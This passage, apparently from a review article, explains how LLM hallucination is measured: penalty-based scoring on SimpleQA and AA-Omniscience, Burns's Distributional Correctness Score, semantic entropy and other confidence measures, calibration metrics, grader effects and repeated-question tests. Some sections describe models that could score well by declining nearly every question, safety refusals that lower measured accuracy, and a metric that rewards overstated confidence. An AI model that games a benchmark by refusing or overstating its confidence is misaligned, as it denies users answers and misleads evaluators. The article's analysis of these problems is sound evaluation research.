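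The test used all of SimpleQA and four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered first without and then with a simple consistency check. In the check, the model produced two independent answers and judged whether they agreed. If they did, it returned the first; otherwise it abstained. This catches many arbitrary errors but misses a false answer that the model gives both times.

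Each cell in the table gives the average score per question, first without the check and then with it. "Closed" means the prompt did not mention the scoring.

| Model | Closed, *L* = 0 | Closed, *L* = 1 | Open, *L* = 0 | Open, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
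| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is plain accuracy, and the check lowered it for every model. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of wrong answers, which the check cut from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject a method that removed about two thirds of these models' errors.

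The second column shows that a penalty is enough to reverse that result, even if the prompt doesn't mention it. Stating the penalty in the prompt had a further benefit, raising Grok 4's score at *L* = 1 from 0.02 to 0.22 without any check. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the model was told to guess freely, so the closed test had understated how many questions it could get right.

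The third column is weaker evidence for the check than it looks. Abstaining makes no sense at *L* = 0, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The gains of 1 or 2 points show that choosing between two attempts helps slightly, but they don't measure the effect of abstaining.

Without the check, all four models had negative scores at *L* = 3 and *L* = 9, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. A negative score at *L* = 3 means more than one wrong answer for every three right ones. With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough to avoid negative scores.

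Abstaining had lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy in the original test. Under an open rubric with no penalty for wrong answers, it abstained on only 1.5% of questions, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%. Its wrong answers also rose, from 20.8% to 76.7%, so its abstentions in the original test had prevented nearly ten wrong answers for each correct answer lost.

The experiment shows that open rubrics would reward developers for adopting a consistency check. It doesn't show that developers would respond to that reward, or that a model trained on such scores would hallucinate less in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues' broader argument, that scoring rules help hallucination persist, depends on both of these claims.

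### AA-Omniscience's two scores

AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis has revised since its launch, deducts *L* = 1 point for each wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues adapted this penalty from a suggestion by SimpleQA's designers. Before each question, they tell the model to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. This instruction ranks the outcomes but omits the size of the penalty, which a fully open rubric would include.

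The grader sorts responses into four groups: correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) and abstained (*a*). One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partially correct, while "28.0" is incorrect. The two main scores are

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

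A partially correct answer neither gains nor loses points, so a model can sometimes avoid a penalty by being vague. For example, if it can reliably estimate a value as about 25 but can't reliably give the decimal, it can answer "25" without losing points.

The hallucination rate is the share of non-correct responses that are wrong answers, so it can differ widely between models with the same net score. On the current question set, Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort has a net score of 46, with 68% of its responses correct and about 22% wrong, so its hallucination rate is 22/32, or about 70%. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest rate, 4%. Gemini 4 Argon is outside the top three on net score, so it scores no higher than Fable 5.1. If it also scores about 46, it answers about 48% of all questions correctly and about 2% wrongly.

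Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and 5% incorrectly. The table uses these rounded figures to show how each model would score per 100 questions if errors carried a larger penalty and its answers stayed the same.

| Model | Correct (*L* = 0) | Wrong | *L* = 1 | *L* = 3 | *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
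| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68 | 22 | 46 | 2 | −130 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59 | 5 | 54 | 44 | 14 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high), at a net score of 46 | 48 | 2 | 46 | 42 | 30 |

Each model ranks first under some penalty for wrong answers. Fable 5.1 suits a user who can check every answer and wants as many right ones as possible. Argon is the safest choice when a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, though it would leave about half the questions without a full answer. For someone who wants to know how often a question will get a wrong answer, the relevant figures are about 2% and 22%, and the 4% and 70% rates exaggerate the difference.

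Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks it first on the firm's overall Intelligence Index, with a score of 65. However, a model can lead that index without having a low hallucination rate.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions when a developer updates a model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on AA-Omniscience than Opus 4.8, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Fable 5.1 likewise had a higher hallucination rate than Fable 5 on the older question set (72.6% against 63.6%), but its accuracy was also higher (67.2% against 65.4%). Calculated from these rates, the share of all questions answered wrongly rose only from about 22% to 24%. The net scores were level because the extra right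 answers cancelled out the extra wrong ones.

The shrinking denominator can also distort a headline score. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave AA-Omniscience 15% of its Intelligence Index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for non-hallucination. If non-hallucination is 100% minus the hallucination rate, Fable 5.1 gets 10 × 0.68 + 5 × 0.31, or about 8.4 index points. Suppose it instead correctly answered every question it now declines or answers only partly, and its other answers stayed the same. It would then have 78% correct, 22% wrong and a hallucination rate of 100%. Its index points would fall to 7.8, even though it gave more correct answers and no more wrong ones. Its net score would rise from 46 to 56.

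### Users, harms and refusals

As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, people rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question. A closed test, which omits the scoring rule from the prompt, is therefore closer to ordinary use. An open rubric includes the rule and tests whether a model can adjust to a stated penalty, which matters to a company that writes instructions for its own chatbot. GPT-5 averaged 0.05 points at *L* = 1 without the rule in the prompt and 0.18 with it. Publishing only the second figure would overstate the model's judgment in everyday conversation, which evaluators can avoid by running both versions.

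A single penalty also can't represent every kind of harm. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym with a false capacity limit for an elevator, where an overestimate is more dangerous than an underestimate. An evaluator could set the penalty *L* separately for each question or type of error, but then the score depends on someone's estimate of the harm. Publishing results for several penalties is simpler and lets readers choose the one that fits their use.

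The standard formula also assumes that abstaining costs nothing. If declining to answer costs *K* points, a model should answer when

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*) > −*K*, or *p* > (*L* − *K*)/(1 + *L*)

With a wrong-answer penalty of *L* = 3, adding an abstention penalty of *K* = 1 lowers the confidence threshold for answering from 75% to 50%. A test that doesn't penalize abstention would undervalue replies that people need, such as telling someone whose parent has collapsed to call an ambulance, even when the model isn't certain of the diagnosis.

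When abstentions aren't penalized, a model can also look good by refusing to answer. When AA-Omniscience launched, a program that declined every question would have scored 0, ahead of all but three of the 36 models. Jackson and colleagues note that no real model came close to this, and the most cautious still attempted 42% of the questions. The hallucination rate is easier to improve by refusing than the net score is. On the September 2026 leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model of that size probably knows few of the answers, so its low rate most likely means that it declined nearly every question it couldn't answer. Reporting accuracy beside the hallucination rate shows when a model with a low rate also gives few correct answers.

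A model may refuse a question for reasons unrelated to uncertainty, such as when a safety filter flags a biology question as dangerous. Under a net score, that refusal earns 0, the same as "I don't know", and it lowers the hallucination rate if the model would otherwise have answered wrongly. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows that the handling of refusals can also greatly change measured accuracy. Claude Fable 5 scored 55.56% on GPQA Diamond when its refusals were counted as failures. When the testing firm Vals AI sent the refused questions to Claude Opus 4.8, the two models together scored 93.18%.

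Artificial Analysis (2026) used the same fallback when it tested Fable 5. The fallback occurred in about 8% of tasks across its index, mostly on science questions from tests including AA-Omniscience. A score from such a run reflects the performance of both models. An evaluator who wants to measure one model's honesty about its knowledge should count safety refusals separately from abstentions.

### Scoring the probabilities behind an answer

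An error penalty treats every correct answer alike, including a lucky guess. In multiple choice, an evaluator with access to a model's internal probabilities can also score how it divides them among the options. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes the Distributional Correctness Score (DCS) for this. The evaluator adds "I don't know" (IDK) to the options and calculates

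DCS = (*p*<sub>correct</sub> − *p*<sub>wrong</sub>) × (1 − *p*<sub>IDK</sub>)

where *p*<sub>wrong</sub> is the total probability on all the wrong options. The score runs from −1 for complete confidence in wrong answers to 1 for complete confidence in the right one, and a model that puts everything on "I don't know" scores 0.

Burns compares two models that each give the correct option a probability of 40%. The first puts 59% on wrong options and 1% on "I don't know". The second puts 21% on wrong options and 39% on "I don't know". Both rank the correct option first, so both get full marks on accuracy and the net score. Their DCS values are (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 = −0.19 and (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 = 0.12. The second model scores higher because it puts more of the remaining 60% on "I don't know" than on wrong options.

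DCS can also penalize errors by multiplying *p*<sub>wrong</sub> by a weight *L*. A model choosing between full commitment to its best answer and full abstention then faces the usual confidence threshold of *L*/(1 + *L*). Burns' formal definition caps this weight at the weight on correct answers, which would limit the threshold to 50%, but the paper later uses a weight of 3 to set a threshold of 75%.

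Burns applied DCS to 12 existing benchmarks and six small models. On half the benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and MMLU-Pro, every model had a negative average. The highest average was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, where its accuracy was 67.8%. On TruthfulQA, Mistral 7B had a net score of 0.1 on a scale from −100 to 100, but its DCS on the same scale was −33.8 because it assigned a lot of probability to false options even when it didn't choose them.

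These figures are hard to interpret as hallucination rates because a user sees only the answer the model gives. A false option with a 30% probability does no harm if the model never outputs it. The probability matters more when a system samples its answers at random, since that option would then appear about 30% of the time.

DCS also rewards a model for overstating its confidence. Suppose a model correctly believes that one option has a 60% chance of being right and another 40%. If it reports those probabilities, its DCS will be 0.2 when the first option is right and −0.2 when the second is, for an average of 0.04. If it puts 100% on the first option, its average will be 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A proper scoring rule gives a model its best expected score when it reports its true probabilities. Burns accepts that DCS is not a proper scoring rule because its aim is to reward trustworthy behavior instead.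 But training a model to maximize DCS could produce one that reports 100% confidence in answers that have a 40% chance of being wrong.

The wording of the added option can also cause problems. Llama 3.2 3B had an accuracy of exactly 0% on COPA, a set of two-option questions about cause and effect, but its DCS was slightly positive. Burns suggests that the model failed to follow the altered format. Most likely, it ranked "I don't know" first every time, which would make accuracy 0% but keep DCS close to zero. An evaluator should try several phrasings of that option before treating the probability assigned to it as a measure of doubt.

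## Measuring confidence

A model can decline the right questions only if it has some indication of which answers are likely to be wrong. A confidence measure gives each answer a score that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. Researchers get these scores from several sources, and which source ranks best can depend on the metric used to compare them and the grader used to judge whether answers are correct.

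### Where the number comes from

Suppose an evaluator asks for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, and the model correctly answers "KRAS G12C".

Token probabilities are the measure of confidence that takes the least computation. A model gives each token a probability as it writes an answer, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer. An answer of three tokens with a probability of 90% each has a probability of 73%, but an answer of 20 such tokens has a probability of only 12%, even if the extra words contain nothing that could be false. A common correction, length normalization, averages the logarithms of the token probabilities, which corresponds to 90% per token for both answers.

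Farquhar and colleagues note that length normalization has little theoretical justification, although it sometimes works. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) concluded that it does harm in nearly all settings. Their question-answering results are less clear, because semantic entropy, one of the measures they tested, ranked in the top three in 56% of tests with normalization and 12.5% without it.

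An evaluator can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any chatbot, including those whose developers hide the token probabilities. However, the model generates the percentage as text, so it may not match how often the model is right.

In P(True), the model checks its own answer. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version in which the model writes several answers, then sees them all alongside its most probable answer and chooses between "(a) True" and "(b) False". The confidence score is the probability the model gives to "a". Their prompt also included up to 20 worked examples, so the method needed some questions with known answers. For a model whose probabilities were unavailable, they asked the question ten times and used the share of "yes" replies as the score.

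An evaluator can also ask the same question repeatedly and measure how far the answers agree. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reports that this usually takes 5 to 10 answers, and so 5 to 10 times the computation of answering once. To reduce the computation, the paper proposes a probe, a small predictor that estimates the agreement from the model's internal activity. On Llama 2 7B, the probe did better than probes trained to predict correctness directly but worse than the methods that need more computation.

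### Semantic entropy on ten answers

Counting identical answers would understate agreement, because "KRAS G12C" and "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" mean the same thing. Semantic entropy avoids this in three steps:

1. **Sample.** The model answers the question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. Farquhar and colleagues also draw one answer with very little randomness, which is the one they grade.
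2. **Cluster.** A language model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. It compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.
3. **Compute the entropy.** If a share *p*<sub>c</sub> of the answers falls in group *c*, the semantic entropy is −Σ *p*<sub>c</sub> ln *p*<sub>c</sub>.

The table works through ten invented answers to the sotorasib question. EGFR is a different protein that other cancer drugs target.

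| Meaning | Answers | Share *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | "KRAS G12C" (3 times), "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" (2), "The G12C variant of KRAS" (1) | 0.6 | 0.306 |
| KRAS G12D | "KRAS G12D" (3) | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| EGFR | "EGFR" (1) | 0.1 | 0.230 |

The semantic entropy is about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if each meant something different. Treating each wording as a separate answer would give 1.50, which would make the model look less certain than it is.

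This counting version is called discrete semantic entropy. The standard version weights each group by the token probabilities of its answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two performed similarly, so the method also works when a model's token probabilities are unavailable.

Semantic entropy measures the model's uncertainty about a question, not its confidence in a particular answer. Here, "KRAS G12C" and "EGFR" both get 0.90, although six of the ten answers are in the "KRAS G12C" group and only one is in the "EGFR" group. Each group's share of the answers can serve as a confidence score for that answer, which gives 60% for "KRAS G12C" and 10% for "EGFR".

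The result depends on how strictly the clustering model compares meanings. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave "1 October 1998" while others gave only "1998". Because the full date implies the year but not the reverse, the program put these answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation. Ten answers is also a small sample. If a model has a 5% chance of giving a different answer each time, that answer will be absent from about 60% of ten-answer samples.

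Refusals need a separate rule because ten replies of "I don't know" have an entropy of zero, just like ten identical factual answers. GPT-4 often declined to answer in one experiment, so Farquhar and colleagues set the entropy to its maximum whenever more than half the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available".

That experiment extended the method to paragraphs. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 little-known people, and the researchers extracted 150 claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, they had a model write six questions that the claim could answer, collected three new answers to each question, and averaged the entropies. Regenerating each sentence would not have worked, because a new version might describe a person's family instead of their job, and that change would not indicate uncertainty about either. The method ranked the claims better than P(True) did. However,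 after the researchers discarded the 20% of claims that each method rated least reliable, P(True) left a slightly larger share of true claims.

### Scoring the confidence

Suppose a model answers ten questions and states a confidence of 90% for five answers and 60% for the other five.

| Stated confidence | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 60% | 2 | 3 | 40% |

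Calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. The evaluator groups answers with similar confidence, finds this gap in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. For example, if two groups of equal size have gaps of 0.10 and 0.20, the calibration error is 0.15.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The ten answers give

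(4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.225

AUROC compares the confidence of every correct answer with that of every wrong one. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and the lower in 2, and the other 10 are ties, which each count as half. The AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71.

Changing only the stated confidence, and leaving the ten answers as they are, shows what each metric rewards.

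| Confidence in the first five and last five answers | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 80% and 40% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 30% and 10% | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 60% and 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The third row has good ranking but bad calibration. The model's confidence is far too low, but AUROC doesn't change because the order of the answers is the same. The last row is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the errors. The second row, which combines calibration with useful ranking, has the best Brier score.

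A model can be well calibrated without answering a single question correctly. If it gets everything wrong and always states 0% confidence, its calibration error and Brier score are both 0, the best possible values. Its AUROC is undefined because there are no correct answers to compare with the wrong ones. Measures of confidence therefore need to be reported alongside accuracy.

Humanity's Last Exam reports both. It requires a confidence from 0% to 100% with each answer and uses root-mean-square calibration error, the square root of the average squared gap. For the ten answers above, this gives 0.16 instead of 0.15. On such a difficult test, the result depends heavily on accuracy. A model that always gives 90% confidence has a calibration error of 82 points if it gets 8% of the questions right and 15 points if it gets 75% right. The error falls only because more answers are correct, since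 a constant 90% doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

An evaluator must convert semantic entropy into a probability before measuring its calibration error, because an entropy of 0.90 does not correspond to any percentage. Researchers therefore usually judge it by how well it ranks answers. Besides AUROC, Farquhar and colleagues use rejection accuracy, which is the accuracy on the answers left after a system rejects those it is least confident in. Rejecting the five answers with 60% confidence in the example raises accuracy from 60% to 80%. The area under the rejection-accuracy curve (AURAC) averages this accuracy over every possible cut-off.

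AURAC shows what a user would gain from filtering one model's answers, but is a poor way to compare confidence measures across models. A useless measure on a model with 90% accuracy has an AURAC of about 0.90, while a perfect measure on a model with 50% accuracy reaches only 0.85. The 50% model must get some answers wrong once it answers more than half the questions.

Estienne and colleagues object to ranking metrics because overconfidence and underconfidence never lower a model's score on them. Their own metric assumes that a user rejects an answer when its chance of being wrong exceeds the penalty for rejecting it. This penalty varies between users, so the metric combines the results for all possible penalties. A setting *n* controls how much the quality of the model's confidence estimates affects the score.

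For open questions with *n* = 1, their formula equals the Brier score plus the error rate. The ten answers score 0.225 + 0.4 = 0.625, and the model that is always wrong with 0% confidence scores 1 instead of the perfect 0 it gets on the Brier score alone. Estienne and colleagues recommend *n* = 0 where accepting a wrong answer could have severe consequences. The penalty for a wrong answer is then 2.4 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%, and it rises without limit as confidence approaches 100%.

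### The 2024 test of semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on TriviaQA, SQuAD 1.1, BioASQ, NQ-Open and SVAMP, a set of elementary math word problems. They used 400 test questions from each set and gave the models no passages. Six open models from 2023, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, answered in single sentences, and GPT-4 graded the answers. The table gives the mean AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and question set.

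| Confidence measure | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy (from token probabilities, ignoring meaning) | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression (a classifier trained on the model's internal state) | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy's average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. P(True) improved with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues suggested that it might catch up on more capable models, so it may rank differently on current models than it does in this table. Embedding regression did worse when its training and test questions came from different sets.

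In another version of the experiment, the models answered as briefly as possible. A program marked a short answer correct if its word-overlap F1 exceeded 0.5. This rule fails on full sentences because they share too few words with a short reference answer, so the two versions used different graders. A gap between their scores would therefore not show the effect of answer length alone.

Semantic entropy should have less of an advantage when answers are short phrases, which leave little room for different wordings. In one of the paper's examples, the model was asked which country has *fado* as its national music. Its repeated answers were almost identical, and both semantic and naive entropy correctly indicated that it was not confabulating. Later results on question sets with mostly one- or two-word reference answers also suggest that simple measures can compete. Ielanskyi and colleagues found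 that the probability of the most likely answer was among the three best measures in 37.5% of their question-answering tests.

### Errors that repeat

The 2024 scores count every wrong answer, including those the model gives repeatedly, which semantic entropy cannot detect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard their results as a lower limit on how well the method detects confabulations, the errors it was designed to find.

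They also infer that confabulations must be a major type of error, because semantic entropy beat embedding regression, which can in principle detect other errors too. This is weak evidence, since embedding regression was trained on only 400 questions per set and may have been a poor detector. Repeated errors can also be common, as Li, Dai and Li found on SQuAD.

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this weakness affects nearly the whole field. They view most confidence measures as forms of clustering, which can show that a model's answers agree but not that they are true. This description fits semantic entropy well but is less convincing for P(True), which they include because a model's internal states form separate groups when it judges an answer true or false. P(True) could in principle give a low score to an answer that the model always repeats, which a measure of agreement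 cannot do.

Their data also show that the measures disagree about which questions are uncertain. Using Qwen2.5-32B on a set of school science questions, they compared the 10% ranked most uncertain by semantic entropy with the 10% ranked most uncertain by P(True). The two lists had a Jaccard similarity of 0.080 (the number of shared questions divided by the number of distinct questions across both lists), so each list shared only about 15% of its questions with the other. Two random lists would share about 10%. The comparison doesn't show which measure is better, and both could be useful if they detect different errors.

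Chen and colleagues want researchers to test confidence measures specifically on confident errors, train models to represent their own uncertainty, and check individual claims against outside evidence. They also favor training detectors on answers already labeled correct or wrong. Such a detector can learn to recognize repeated errors, but in the 2024 results, one such method, embedding regression, performed worse on unfamiliar questions.

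### How graders change the ranking

Calibration error, the Brier score and AUROC all depend on someone deciding which answers are correct. Ielanskyi and colleagues showed how much a researcher could improve a confidence measure's ranking by choosing a favorable grader. They ranked 14 measures on several question sets and models, first averaging the results from several language-model judges and then using whichever grader favored each measure most. The table gives the share of tests in which each measure finished in the top three.

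| Confidence measure | Average of judges | Most favorable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 12.5% | 50% |
| Perplexity (average token probability) | 12.5% | 44% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| P(True) | 25% | 37.5% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalized | 56% | 67% |

A confidence measure chosen at random would finish in the top three 21% of the time. A favorable grader raises perplexity from below that rate to twice that rate. Even answer length, with longer answers counted as less certain, can look like a strong measure.

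The threshold for counting an answer as correct can have the same effect. Suppose a program scores three answers by their similarity to the reference answer, and two confidence measures rate them as follows.

| Answer | Similarity to the reference | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% | 60% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 30% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 60% | 30% |

If answers with a similarity above a threshold of 0.3 count as correct, answers 1 and 2 are correct. Measure B then has a perfect AUROC of 1, while measure A has 0.5. If the threshold is 0.6, only answer 1 is correct, and the two scores swap. Chen and colleagues point out that the ranking of methods in published evaluations also changes with the threshold.

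Even a grader with purely random errors lowers AUROC. If it gives the wrong label with probability *p*, and correct and wrong answers are equally common, Ielanskyi and colleagues show that

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2*p*) + *p*

If 10% of correctness labels are wrong at random, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. AUROC compares pairs of answers, one labeled correct and one labeled incorrect. In 81% of pairs both labels are right, and the AUROC is still 0.80. In 18% one label is wrong, so the answers are either both correct or both incorrect, and the AUROC is 0.50, the level of chance. In the remaining 1% both labels are wrong, which reverses the AUROC to 0.20. The weighted average is 0.81 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.74.

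Grading errors lower the measured AUROC more when wrong answers are rare. If 90 of 100 answers are correct, a grader that mislabels 10% of answers at random will label nine correct answers as wrong and one wrong answer as correct. Half of the 18 answers it labels wrong are actually correct, and an AUROC of 0.80 falls to about 0.65. Confidence measures for strong models therefore need especially accurate graders.

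Given enough questions, random grading errors don't change the order of the measures, but they shrink the gaps between them. In the balanced case, a measure at 0.80 loses 0.06, while one at 0.60 loses 0.02. Systematic errors can reverse the order. For example, a grader that tends to reject long answers will favor any confidence measure that gives such answers low scores.

Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, measured the effect of real graders. They had people grade four small models' answers to 300 questions from TriviaQA and AmbigQA, which includes ambiguous questions. For each of 12 combinations of model and question type, they ranked seven confidence measures by AUROC, first using the human grades and then using grades from a range of automatic graders. They rated each automatic grader by its F1 against the human grades. The table averages their results over the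 12 combinations, or over 11 for medium-quality graders, because one combination had none.

| Quality of the automatic grader | Average rank of the truly best measure | Average rank of the truly worst measure |
|---|---|---|
| Good (F1 above 0.7) | 1.7 | 6.2 |
| Medium (0.3 to 0.7) | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Bad (below 0.3) | 4.4 | 4.1 |

If the seven measures were ranked at random, each would have an average rank of 4. Bad graders therefore made the best measure look no better than the worst. Even a common grader, exact match, was bad for Llama 8B's answers to TriviaQA. For the same answers, ROUGE-L was good with a threshold of 0.1 but only medium with 0.3.

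Ilia and Aziz found that grading errors hurt the most informative measures most, as the formula for random errors predicts. But a grader's overall quality only roughly predicted how much it distorted the ranking, because the distortion also depended on whether its errors fell on high-confidence or low-confidence answers.

The human rankings are also limited because each combination had only 100 questions. If 30 answers are wrong, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.05, which may help explain why no measure consistently ranked first. On TriviaQA, a measure of how often repeated answers don't contradict the main one ranked first for both Qwen models and last for both Llama models. Semantic entropy did not rank first in any of the 12 combinations.

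Few researchers check for these problems. Ilia and Aziz reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation, published between 2020 and 2026. Of these, 61 used automatic graders, and only 14 of those 61 compared the automatic grades with human ones.

### Fairer comparisons

Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend using several judges with different models and prompts, calculating AUROC separately for each, and averaging the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the AUROC reached 0.04, as large as many differences between methods. Using four judges cut it roughly in half, and using more than ten helped little. Cost is a weak reason to use only one judge, since all the judging in their experiments cost about $40.

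Averaging across judges does not remove errors they share, such as those caused by a wrong reference answer. Ielanskyi and colleagues therefore also use tasks that a program can check without a reference answer, such as writing code that must pass tests or text that must satisfy stated constraints.

Some tests of confidence measures need no correctness labels. An evaluator can shuffle more and more of the words in a passage and see whether the model's uncertainty rises, or check whether uncertainty is higher for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones. These tests are harder to manipulate, but they don't measure how well a confidence measure detects wrong answers. A measure could respond strongly to scrambled text and still fail to flag an answer that repeats a common misconception.

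Ielanskyi and colleagues use the Elo rating system from chess to combine the results. Each test of two measures on the same model and dataset counts as a game, and the measure with the higher score wins. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1 that the higher-rated measure will beat the other on a given test. No measure was best at everything, and simple ones often did well, especially outside question answering. An overall rating hides that variation, so it is safer to choose a measure by its results on the intended task.

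Human grades are still the most direct check on automatic grading. *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health* compared semantic entropy with perplexity by asking GPT-4o 1,670 questions from the membership exam for British obstetricians and gynecologists, ten times each. Certified specialists independently graded the answers to 105 of them, which is a practical way to get human grades in a specialist subject. With a similar sample, an evaluator can test whether the confidence measures rank in the same order under human and automatic grades, as Ilia and Aziz recommend. A sample of about 100 can expose a badly misleading grader, but it is too small to settle a difference of a few hundredths in AUROC.

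### Asking again on another day

Semantic entropy usually compares answers collected in one session. The UK fact-checking charity Full Fact instead asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports a manual check of the repeated answers to 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and asylum support. Full Fact considers a chatbot consistent if it gives materially the same answer over time and when the question is reworded.

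Many of the answers were accurate and reliable. Full Fact found a handful of clear failures of consistency, including one case where a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. It also found outdated information presented as current, and rules for one part of the UK presented as if they applied everywhere. The test used 22 questions, which is too few to estimate reliably how often such failures happen.

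Repeated testing can reveal errors that a single test would probably miss. If a chatbot has an independent 5% chance each day of answering a question wrongly, a single test has a 5% chance of catching the error, while daily tests over ten weeks have a 97% chance of catching it at least once.

A chatbot's answer can change between days for more reasons than it can within a session. The developer may have updated the model or its instructions, a web search may have returned different pages, or the facts may have changed. If the facts have changed, the chatbot should change its answer, and one that repeats last week's benefit rate is consistent but wrong. The evaluator therefore has to date the reference answers and update them during the test.

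Consistency measured through an API, the connection that lets other programs use a model, may not carry over to a consumer app, which may add searches or instructions. When Full Fact (2026) published a separate test of chatbots in August, Google objected that models tested through an API differ from what users see.

An evaluator can separate these causes by asking each question several times a day and recording the model version and any search results. If answers vary as much within a day as between days, randomness alone may explain the changes. If answers agree within each day but switch from Sunday to Monday, the evaluator can use the records to check whether the model, its sources or the correct answer changed.

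## Combining several benchmarks

In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score on FACTS, a set of factuality tests from Google DeepMind. On AA-Omniscience, however, when it didn't answer correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. When Vectara asked it to summarize documents, 13.6% of its summaries contained hallucinations, and it didn't make the chart of the top 25 models. The older and cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ranked first on that chart.

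Newer models also rank differently on different measures. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate on the current AA-Omniscience questions, 4%. Claude Opus 5.5 at its maximum setting is not among the lowest three, so its rate is at least 14%. Its net score is 48 and its accuracy is at most 66%, so at most 18% of its responses are wrong and its hallucination rate is at most about 53%. Yet Opus 5.5 has a higher net score than Argon, and in October 2026 it also led HLE-Diamond, the shortened version of Humanity's Last Exam. Both tests are closed-book, so they don't show which model would summarize a document more faithfully.

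### What another benchmark adds

Evaluators combine benchmarks partly to cover failures that a single test would miss. A closed-book test, for example, gives the model no passage to misread. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) note in *Hallucinations in LLMs* that hallucination benchmarks often cover only one task, such as question answering or summarization. Even within one benchmark, the gap between two models can depend on the type of question. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on HLE-Diamond's reasoning questions, but 58% and 50% respectively on its knowledge questions.

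Researchers proposing a new hallucination detector have a different reason to use several sets, which is to show that it works in more than one domain. Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets covering trivia, search queries, Wikipedia, biomedicine and arithmetic, which is better evidence of generality than five trivia sets would be. But all five tests were closed-book, so they don't show how semantic entropy performs on open-book questions.

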